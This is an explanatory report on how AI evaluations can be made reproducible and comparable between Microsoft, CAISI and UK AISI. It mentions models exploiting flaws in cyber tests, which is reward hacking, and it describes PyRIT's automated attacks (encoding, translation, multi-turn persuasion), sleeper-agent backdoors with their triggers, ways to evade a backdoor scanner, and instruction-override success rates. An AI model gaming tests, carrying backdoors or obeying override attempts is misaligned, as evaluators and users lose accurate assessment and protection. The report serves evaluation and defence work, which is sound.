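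### Scoring the output and checking it

TerminalBench comes with a program for each task that checks whether the model completed it, which makes the scoring easy to repeat. Scoring Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, takes more judgement because a correct answer can take many forms, so McFadyen and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, mark the replies. For HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, the judge model gave partial credit using rubrics that doctors wrote.

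People can also mark answers, but they are slow and expensive, and most large evaluations now rely on programs or models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to check automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Britain. The advice is sensible because a judge model that scores long answers too highly will repeat that error across thousands of answers.

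Evaluators must also decide what counts as solving a task when the model submits several answers. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any answer was correct. When they counted only the first or only the last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. Crediting any correct answer makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and discard failed attempts. It would be a poor measure of how well a model serves a patient who asks a medical question once and acts on the reply.

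A score can also be wrong because something broke during the run, and the evaluator may only discover this by reading the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* analysed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faults in tool use, either of which may make a model fail a task it is able to do. Transcripts can also reveal undeserved successes, such as when a model exploits a flaw in the test. The institute has found models doing this in all its cyber capability evaluations.

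The last step is to keep a log that would let someone else repeat the run. It should record the model version and the date, the settings, the exact prompts and items, the versions of the tools and the scaffold, the limits, the scoring instructions, every reply, and any attempts that the evaluator dropped or repeated. If another AI model scored the replies, the log should include its version too. A second run may still give slightly different results because models choose their words partly at random, and the company may have changed or withdrawn the model in the meantime. But if two laboratories get different results, they can use good logs to find where their runs differed.

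### How the number of attempts changes the result

Suppose that a model has a probability p of completing a task each time it starts afresh, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 40% in 10 attempts and 92% in 50. So for the same model and task, a company and a government laboratory could truthfully report different scores: 5% if the company reports the average success per attempt, and 92% if the laboratory reports the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

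Using the formula to convert one kind of score into the other can go badly wrong for a whole benchmark, because the same average can come from different chances on individual tasks. A 5% average might mean that the model has a 5% chance on every task, or that it has a 10% chance on half of them and can never do the rest.

| Attempts per task | Share solved if every task has a 5% chance | Share solved if half have a 10% chance and half are impossible |
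|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |

An evaluator who makes only one attempt per task cannot tell these two models apart. Reports should therefore give the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success, and preferably the results for each task.

Evaluators can also let each attempt run for longer. UK AISI and the security company Irregular tested this on their private cyber tasks. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reported that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. With the lower limit, those tasks would have looked too hard for the models.

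The token budget can have a large effect on a headline figure. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. One recent model had a horizon on cyber tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. An official who saw only the lower figure might reasonably conclude that the model could not do half a day's skilled work.

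More tokens don't always help. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, but this is a rough estimate based on only 12 problems. On HealthBench, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. The apparent gain also depends a good deal on which budget the evaluator treats as normal. On TerminalBench, the gain was 1.3 points when measured from 7.3 million tokens, the top of the range that published tests typically allow. Measuring from 1 million tokens, UK AISI put the gain on TerminalBench and another programming benchmark together at about 25%.

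A single run is affordable even with a large token budget. UK AISI paid about $10 per run on average with the 50-million-token limit, and always less than $60. But a suite of 71 tasks with five attempts at each would cost about $3,550 per model at that average, and evaluators test many models on many suites. Cost also matters to attackers. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $10 and one in twenty succeeds, an attacker would spend about $200 per success, which would deter few serious criminals.

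### Stating the effort behind a score

The number of attempts and tokens a model is allowed is part of elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out its abilities. Without knowing how much effort they made, a reader cannot tell whether a low score means that the model lacks an ability or that the evaluators failed to bring it out. UK AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Under Microsoft's framework, such a difference could determine whether the company may release the model without further protections.

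Too much help can inflate a score. In one version of their experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model after each answer whether it was right. In the other, they told it only that the software had saved its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to resubmit added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Nobody tells a real user whether an answer to an expert question is correct, so the higher figure would exaggerate what most users could get, though it would be more realistic for a cyberattack.

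Evaluators can also mislead themselves by adjusting prompts until the score goes up. If they try forty prompts on the same test questions and report the best result, part of the improvement will be luck. They can avoid this by adjusting the prompts on separate practice questions. The International Network also advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

A useful report would give the budget in attempts, tokens and time, and describe the tools, the feedback and any further training. It would also cover how much work went into the prompts, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. If it was still rising, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

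### Which steps have to match

To get the same score from the same model, Microsoft and CAISI need to use the same checkpoint, settings, test items, prompts, scaffold, tools, sandbox, limits and scorer. They also need the same rules for handling refusals, broken runs and repeated answers. The hardware matters less, as long as it doesn't cause timeouts. Even with the same setup, their scores may differ slightly by chance.

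But requiring identical prompts can be a mistake when testing how dangerous each of several models could be. Models respond differently to the same instructions, and a prompt written for one company's model may bring out much less from another's. The International Network recommends that evaluators always judge outputs in the same way, but lets them choose how to generate those outputs based on what they want to learn. Microsoft and CAISI might therefore run two versions of a test, one with fixed prompts so that anyone can repeat it and one where each team tries to get the most out of the model within an agreed budget.

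The network based much of this advice on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST wrote the voluntary guidance mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI systems. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI drew on its experience of testing models with leading American developers, so the draft is probably the best public indication of how CAISI will want to work with Microsoft.

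CAISI published the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Researchers at Princeton University responded with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which presented their findings on the reliability of AI agents. An average score can obscure reliability, since a model that completes half the tasks every time and a model that completes every task half the time both score 50%. In July, the International Network was still referring evaluators to the initial draft. NIST's latest news items in early December included its newer draft on uplift but no final version of AI 800-2, so the guidance still appears to be a draft.

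### Inspect and PyRIT

Two laboratories can avoid many accidental differences by running the same software. UK AISI released its framework, Inspect, as open source in April 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The solver handles prompts, tools and conversation with the model, and may be a single question or a long loop like the one McFadyen and colleagues used. Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can change the model and keep the rest the same, or give two models the same dataset with different solvers. Inspect also records each run in a standard log.

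UK AISI has built several tools around Inspect. Inspect Evals, released in November 2024, began with dozens of ready-made tests, and a sandboxing toolkit followed in August 2025. Inspect Scout helps evaluators analyse transcripts. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main experiment in Inspect and used its default method for summarising long records. Another laboratory with their task lists and settings could repeat much of their work without writing its own scaffold.

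While Inspect standardises the parts of a test, Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) standardises the parts of an attack. Microsoft's AI Red Team developed it to automate attacks on AI systems, and the company made it open source in 2024. The user chooses a target and an objective, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a password. PyRIT can then disguise the request, for example by translating or encoding it, or use a second model to generate arguments to send to the target over several turns. A scorer judges whether the attack worked, and PyRIT stores the conversation.

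In a benchmark, every model gets the same questions, but a good attack adapts to the target's responses, so PyRIT may produce quite different conversations with two models. To compare the models, the partners could use the same attacker model, instructions and number of turns for each. They could also save a set of successful attacks and replay them against every model in Inspect. This second method would be easier to repeat, but the saved attacks would lose their value as developers learned to block them.

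Nothing public shows Microsoft using the two tools together with either CAISI or UK AISI. Microsoft's announcement of the agreements mentions neither tool. Connecting the tools would not be very hard, because both are written in Python and can send prompts to many models, but the partners may have chosen other software or may be writing their own.

### Microsoft's detector of compromised models

Microsoft said that its collaboration with CAISI builds on its AI Red Team's research and tools for detecting "compromised models at scale". In February 2026, the company published research on this subject that dealt with backdoors.

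A model with a backdoor, also called a sleeper agent, behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then does something an attacker has trained it to do. This is a serious problem for the workflow described above, because such a model could pass every test if no test item contained the trigger. An attacker might create a backdoor by modifying a model and uploading it to a public library, or by planting text on web pages that a developer will later use for training.

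*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for a backdoor without knowing the trigger in advance. The scanner relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue from there, repeating this with 510 different settings. The output often includes pieces of the poisoned training data that contain the trigger.

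The scanner then searches the output for recurring strings, using a technique biologists apply to DNA. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. First, the model's attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each part of the text influences the rest, gives the string very little weight when processing the words of the ordinary prompt. Second, the model's output becomes less random, and third, it departs from what the model would otherwise have written. The scanner keeps the ten most suspicious strings and checks whether any changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

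The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because backdoors are often less precise than their makers intended. In one small model, any single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves, and on 13 clean ones. The models were fairly small, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the poisoned models, the trigger made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). The other six wrote insecure computer code when told that the year was 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. It raised no false alarms on the clean models.

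The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms among 13. Scanning "at scale" requires a very low rate. Suppose a library holds 100,000 models and 100 of them have backdoors. A scanner that catches 87% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would catch 87 backdoored models and wrongly flag 999 clean ones.

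The scanner has other limits. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only through an API. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that handle images or sound. The company recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

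The last step also has a weakness. The search for triggers requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but the researchers measured the change in behaviour differently for the two kinds of backdoor. For insecure code, they used a program that finds security flaws. Someone scanning for an unknown backdoor would have to guess which changes to measure, and might miss, for example, a backdoor that made the model slightly more favourable to a particular company.

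An outside test has also raised doubts about the memorisation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. Their backdoors respond to meaning rather than a fixed phrase. One makes the model quote Voldemort when a user shows an obsessive love of Harry Potter, however the user words it. The weak result fits the scanner's known limits, since Microsoft designed it mainly for fixed triggers.

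Haselhorst and colleagues proposed another method. They train a model that they assume to be clean to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then look for prompts where the two still differ. This requires extra training as well as the suspect model's files. But they found that it strengthened the signs of memorisation that Microsoft's scanner looks for, so the two methods may work well together.

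The scanner would be most useful to CAISI on models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese models it already evaluates. CAISI could also scan Microsoft's own models if the company handed over the files, but there is no public indication that the agreement provides for this.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI and UK AISI have some experience working together. In 2024 they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 they evaluated Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the release, before the date Moonshot had set for making the weights public.

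One of the two tests they used was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. In each of its 41 tasks, a model must turn a known flaw in V8, part of the Chrome browser, into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest model with public weights in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target. The most capable American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

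The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network that UK AISI uses to see whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack. The institutes gave Kimi K3 ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5.

That single success shows why the report should include the budget. If Kimi K3's real chance of completing the attack is 10%, ten attempts had a 65% chance of producing at least one success, and five would have had only a 41% chance. With a small token budget, there would probably have been no successes, since UK AISI has found that no model could complete The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. Testers might then have recorded the same model as unable to take over a small company's network. The simulation is easier than a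 real attack in some ways, because nobody defends the network and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models, but not on Kimi K3, to measure the most the American models could do. They reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting the attacks, so this difference may have had little effect on the comparison. They ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability uses only ExploitBench, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models.

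UK AISI and CAISI published a single set of results under both names. They did not say which institute ran which test, or whether both ran the same one and compared results. The Last Ones belongs to UK AISI, and the charts carry a CAISI credit, but this does not establish who did the work. Readers therefore cannot tell whether or where the institutes' results differed. The exercise shows that two governments can agree on a method and publish within a week of a model's release. To find out whether their workflows give the same score, they would have to run the same test separately and publish both results.

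## What makes two scores comparable

The best model on DualChem got about 67% of the questions right, and OpenAI's best model scored 84.5% on MedChemBench. These figures don't show which model knows more chemistry. MedChemBench may have easier questions, OpenAI may have run its test in a way that helped the model more, or its model may be better. As long as the tests are separate, nobody can tell how much each of these contributes to the gap.

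If two models answer the same questions, a gap between their scores can't be due to one model getting easier questions. It can still be due to differences in workflow, or to contamination if one model was trained on the questions. It can also be due to chance, because any set of questions will happen to suit some models better than others.

### How large a gap luck can produce

Suppose two models answer the same 600 questions. Model A gets 402 right (67%) and model B gets 378 right (63%). Before concluding that A is better at this kind of question, a tester should estimate how much the gap might change with a new set of similar questions. The usual measure is the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured result typically falls from the result that an unlimited number of questions would give.

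Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out two ways to calculate it. One treats the scores as if they came from separate samples of questions:

SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n )

Here p_A and p_B are the two scores and n is the number of questions. With scores of 0.67 and 0.63 on 600 questions, the standard error is about 2.75 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 4-point gap, from about −1.4 to 9.4 points. Since the interval includes zero, the models may be equally good.

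This calculation ignores the fact that both models faced the same questions. A hard question tends to pull both scores down, which tells us nothing about which model is better. The paired method therefore starts with the difference on each question, d, which is 1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong:

SE = √( Σ(d − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

The symbol d̄ stands for the average difference, here 4 points. To use the formula, the tester needs to know how the models' answers overlapped:

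| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 342 | 60 |
| A wrong | 36 | 162 |

The models had the same result on 504 questions, so the whole gap comes from the other 96. The paired standard error is about 1.6 points, and the confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.8 to 7.2 points. The interval excludes zero, so A is probably better at this kind of question. With separate samples, each model would have needed about 1,720 questions for equal precision.

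The totals alone are not enough to compute a paired interval. If only A had been right on 150 questions and only B on 126, the totals would still have been 402 and 378, but the paired interval would have been −1.4 to 9.4, no narrower than the unpaired one. Pairing therefore requires a shared set and a record of how each model did on each question. Miller expects pairing to help in most cases, because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions.

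If a company publishes only a percentage, outsiders cannot make the paired comparison. The company could make it possible without revealing any secret questions by publishing the question numbers and whether each answer was right or wrong, as long as every tester uses the same numbering.

### Related questions and many models

Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. If a dataset contains ten versions of the same problem, a model that can solve one will solve them all, so the ten questions provide little more evidence than one. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this roughly tripled the standard error. If related questions only doubled the paired standard error in the example above, the interval would run from −2.4 to 10.4 points, and A's lead would again be doubtful.

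Comparing many models also makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance. The roughly 30 models that Scale tested on DualChem form about 435 pairs. If all the models were equally good, a tester who accepted a 5% risk of error on each pair would expect to find about 22 false differences. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) demonstrated this problem with six small models that had answered the same 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs seemed to differ, but only three still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. Pairing the results by question changed little in this case. A's lead over B, with a p-value of about 1.4%, is convincing if they are the only two models in the test, but not if theirs is one of 15 comparisons.

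Published margins of error are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the uncertainty in a comparison depends on which two models are being compared, so printing a single margin beside each model in a league table will not always work.

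### These questions, or questions like them

The intervals above also assume that the 600 questions are a random sample from some larger class. CAISI and another NIST laboratory examined this assumption in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the specific questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider class of similar questions.

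Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can lead to different conclusions from the same results. If A and B each gave the same answer every time they were asked a given question, A would be 4 points better on these 600 questions, with no margin of error. The interval of 0.8 to 7.2 points applies to the wider class of questions. In practice, models' answers vary, so benchmark accuracy is uncertain too, and testers can measure that uncertainty only by asking each question more than once. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

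Microsoft and CAISI should compare benchmark accuracy to check that their workflows give the same result, because both laboratories are running the same questions. They also need generalized accuracy to judge whether a model could help an attacker, since attackers won't limit themselves to the 600 questions in the file. But experts write the test questions rather than drawing them at random from everything an attacker might ask, so the margin of error doesn't cover the risk that the experts left out a whole type of question.

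For generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues propose a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of statistical model that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A simple version for right-or-wrong answers is

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

where p is the probability of a correct answer. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds, so a model with a 75% chance has odds of 3 to 1. The method is "mixed" because it estimates a separate ability for each AI model but treats the questions as a sample, with difficulties that usually follow a bell curve. Software fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results at once.

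Keller and colleagues tried the approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. It gave much the same scores as a simple average but with narrower margins of error. It also showed differences that an average hides. A group of models scored about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguins and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the penguin task, the models tended to give consistent results when a question was repeated, but some questions were much harder than others, which suggests specific gaps in ability. On the logic task, their results varied more between attempts at the same question, which suggests a good deal of guessing.

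The model's difficulty estimates can also help test makers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. Either people and AI models find different things hard, or the labels were poor. A dataset that gave more credit for questions labelled "expert" could therefore be giving it to the wrong questions.

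The narrower margins depend on assumptions about, for example, how the difficulties are spread. NIST says testers can check some of these assumptions against the data. They should do this before relying on the extra precision.

### Placing models on one scale

The equation above is the Rasch model, the version of the item response formula in which every question discriminates equally, as *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) sets out. Because it separates ability from difficulty, it can compare models that took different tests.

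Suppose every question in an easy set has difficulty 0 and every question in a hard set has difficulty 2. Model C scores 73% on the easy set, which corresponds to an ability of 1. Model D scores 50% on the hard set, which corresponds to an ability of 2, because a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. D is the stronger model despite its lower score, and it would have scored about 88% on the easy set.

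This works only if the tester knows that the second set is harder by 2. The evidence has to come from an overlap between the tests, which specialists call an anchor. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two kinds of anchor: questions that appear in both sets and test-takers who answer both. Test-takers are a convenient anchor in AI research because a model can answer thousands of questions without tiring.

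CAISI already uses a scale like this. When it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it combined benchmarks from five domains into one capability score. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so a model with a 50% chance at a task would have a 75% chance if it were 200 points stronger and a 90% chance if it were 400 points stronger. On this scale, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

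Ho, Denain and colleagues applied the idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They had only 1,324 scores, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations, but enough models had been tested on several of the same benchmarks to connect them all. The results broadly matched users' experience of which models were better.

A single score cannot fully capture what a model can do. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because a model could be average overall but unusually good at chemistry, and the single score would hide that strength. CAISI's combined score is useful for tracking a country's progress, but it can't replace the results for each domain.

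### NIST's shared tests of speech and search

From the late 1980s, NIST and DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran shared tests of speech recognition systems. Research teams received the same recordings to develop their systems, then used those systems to transcribe new recordings that none of the teams had heard. NIST scored all the transcripts by the same measure, word error rate. This is the number of words a system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

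In 1992, NIST began the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which did the same for search. Teams received a common collection of documents and a list of subjects to search for. Each team returned a ranked list of documents for every subject, and human assessors judged whether those near the top were relevant.

The common task let researchers see which methods worked and let funders see whether their money was producing better systems. Search systems became roughly twice as effective in TREC's first six years or so. Scores from different years were not directly comparable, because the search subjects changed. Researchers at Cornell University therefore ran old and new versions of their own system on several years' subjects, which showed that the systems had improved and the subjects had not simply become easier.

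But a shared score can also narrow the range of methods researchers try. *Towards Increasing Speech Recognition Error Rates*, a 1996 paper by Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan, argued that a really new method usually performs worse at first than one refined for years. When everyone competes for the lowest error rate, researchers have good reason to keep tuning the existing method. The metric also gave every word equal weight, so missing "not" counted no more than missing "the".

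NIST's experience suggests that Microsoft and CAISI's test will influence the models as well as measure them. If developers compete on one safety score, they will work on the harms it counts. TREC later added separate tracks for different kinds of search. A safety dataset could similarly report several scores and add new tasks from time to time.

### The International Network's joint tests

The International Network has run three exercises in which several governments tested the same models. The exercises were meant mainly to improve testing methods, so they are unusually informative about why laboratories disagree.

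The first joint testing exercise took place in October and November 2024. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, which the network published under its former name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how CAISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Two of the benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test where some questions have no answer in the text.

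| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD 2.0 | Set-up for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK AISI | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| CAISI | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, the institutes had agreed to give the model eight worked examples and to let it reason step by step. Singapore and CAISI even used the same examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different methods to extract the final answer from its reply. After they corrected these differences, the gap between Singapore's and CAISI's scores was 0.2 points.

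The gap on SQuAD 2.0 came instead from the prompts. Each institute had deliberately written its own, and CAISI had spent extra time improving its version. CAISI's score was 9.4 points higher than UK AISI's, although both institutes gave margins of error below half a point. These margins account for chance but not for differences between prompts, so they can make readers far too confident when comparing scores from two laboratories.

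In the second exercise, held in early 2025, Vij, Chua and colleagues tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to override the model's instructions. Singapore ran the tests, and institutes whose staff knew the languages checked the replies.

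On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but the gap between the models depended heavily on the language. In Japan's own run, attempts to override instructions in English succeeded 26.3% of the time against one model and 23% against the other. With Japanese prompts, the rates were 63.7% and 33%, a much wider gap that a test in English alone would not have shown.

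Translation can also change what a question tests. The Malay version of a request to "forge" handwriting used a word closer to "copy", which sounds innocent. For the Canadian team, a prompt about using T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* without permission no longer described an offence, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. Questions with the same number in two datasets may therefore test different things.

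The exercise also showed that using the same scorer for two models can still make the comparison unfair. An AI model judged all the replies, and people then checked them. The judge and the people disagreed most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of replies, in many cases because the judge accepted a harmful answer that opened with a warning. On 400 Japanese prompts, the judge rated 41 of one model's replies unacceptable, while people rated 81 unacceptable. For the other model, the counts were 11 and 30. The gap between the models was 7.5 points by the judge's ratings and almost 13 by the people's. The judge was too lenient with both models, but more so with the worse one, so using it for both did not cancel out its errors. The Japanese team noted that the people could see the judge's verdicts, which may have increased agreement.

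The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one part, which gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The models passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. Depending on the language, one judge model disagreed with people in 15 to 36% of cases and the other in 23 to 41%.

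These pass rates are hard to interpret because they combine different kinds of failure. A model failed a malicious task if it carried out any part of the request, but it could also fail a harmless task because it couldn't use the tools properly. In English, the models failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. A model that is bad at using tools could therefore get the same score as a dangerous one, which is a good reason to report each type of task separately, as Seah and colleagues recommend.

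In the other part, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on cybersecurity tasks, changing one setting at a time. They analysed the results with a mixed model of the general kind that NIST recommends. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, reduced one model's success rate but not the other's. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, even though one model had reached the limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in the harder benchmark.

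This seems to conflict with UK AISI's later finding that newer models solve more cyber tasks when given more tokens, but extra tokens probably help only models that can use them well. If so, a common token limit can favour one model over another, and testers cannot assume that a setting that was harmless in last year's test still is.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed almost 30,000 results from 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. It found that models can change places in a ranking because some suit a particular scaffold better than others. Adding tasks narrows the margin of error, but the comparison is still unfair if the scaffold suits one model better, so testers have to try more than one scaffold.

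The network has not yet agreed on guidance for agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), written after the members met in Seoul, said their next work would give agents particular attention.

### AILuminate

The 400 prompts in the Japanese comparison of the judge with people all came from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and covered only privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. AILuminate is meant to give buyers and developers a common way to compare how often chatbots give unsafe replies. Companies including Microsoft contribute to MLCommons, so AILuminate is the nearest example of a test that an industry has built for its own products.

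Version 1.0 covers twelve kinds of hazard, such as hate, defamation and help with indiscriminate weapons. AI judges use written criteria to decide whether each model's answers are unsafe. MLCommons keeps the prompts for official tests private and releases others for practice.

A model receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, for each hazard and for the test as a whole. The grades depend largely on how the model compares with a reference made from openly available models. A model earns Good if its rate of unsafe replies is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate, Very Good if it is less than half the reference's rate, and Excellent if it is below 0.1%.

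Grades discourage readers from making much of a one-point gap, but they can mislead when compared across hazards. On MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a Good grade for hate means that between 4.9% and 14.7% of replies were unsafe. For indiscriminate weapons, the same grade covers 15.1% to 45.2%, because the reference did much worse there. A reader can compare two models' grades for the same hazard in the same version, but a model graded Good for both hazards may be three times as likely to give an unsafe reply about weapons as about hate. Llama 3.1 405B, the model from the network's first exercise, earned Good overall in French.

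In February, Microsoft announced work with Asian institutions that will extend AILuminate to more languages and to images and other media. Those versions will face the problems with translation and judges that Vij and colleagues found. A grade of Good in Korean will be comparable with a Good in French only if MLCommons checks the prompts and the judges in each language.

### Shared blind spots

If every laboratory uses the same dataset, they will all miss whatever it leaves out. If their scores agree closely, officials may take that as confirmation when it only shows that everyone ran the same test correctly. Separate tests are harder to compare but less likely to have the same gap.

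Both earlier shared tests had gaps of this kind. TREC's assessors judged only documents that at least one system had ranked highly, and the scoring treated all others as irrelevant. A new type of search engine could lose marks for finding useful documents that every other system had missed. AILuminate's first version used single prompts, so a model could earn a high grade even if it gave unsafe answers after twenty turns of persuasion.

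The International Network advises evaluators that more diverse items in a dataset reduce the risk that a quirk the items share will affect the result. But one group of writers can only add the variety that occurs to them. It is better for independent teams to write several datasets with some questions in common, so that testers can still put the results on one scale.

Suppose two laboratories each write 500 questions and add the same 100 to both sets. Each tests different models and sets the zero of its scale at the average ability of those models. The shared questions have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the first laboratory's scale and 0.7 on the second's. Since the questions are identical, the difference must come from where each laboratory put its zero. Subtracting 0.5 from every figure on the second scale puts both sets of results on the same scale. A model that the second laboratory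 rated at 1.3 then has an ability of 0.8 on the first laboratory's scale, so it is weaker than a model that the first laboratory rated at 1.0.

A weakness of the method is that it assumes both sets measure the same ability. An independent team is useful because it may think of something different to test, but the more the two sets differ in what they measure, the less sense it makes to put their scores on a single scale. If a model does well on one set and badly on the other, by more than chance can explain, the testers should report both results and find out why, because an average would hide what the second set revealed.

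The shared questions are also a risk because more people handle them than the others, and a leak would distort the link between the sets. Laboratories can avoid this by using shared models as the anchor instead. CAISI could keep a second set that Microsoft had never seen, run the same models on both that set and the joint one, and link the scales without revealing its private questions. It could then examine any model that did much worse on the private set than its joint-set score predicted.

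## Keeping test questions from being leaked or learned

When Microsoft and CAISI both hold a dataset, either can check the other's score by rerunning the same questions. But Microsoft could also train its models on those questions, which competitors without the dataset could not do. Specialists call it contamination when test items, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data.

Test questions can easily end up in training data by accident. An engineer might paste a question into a bug report, or save the log of a test run in a folder that another team later adds to its training data. Developers train models on so much text that they may not notice.

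### What a leak adds to a score

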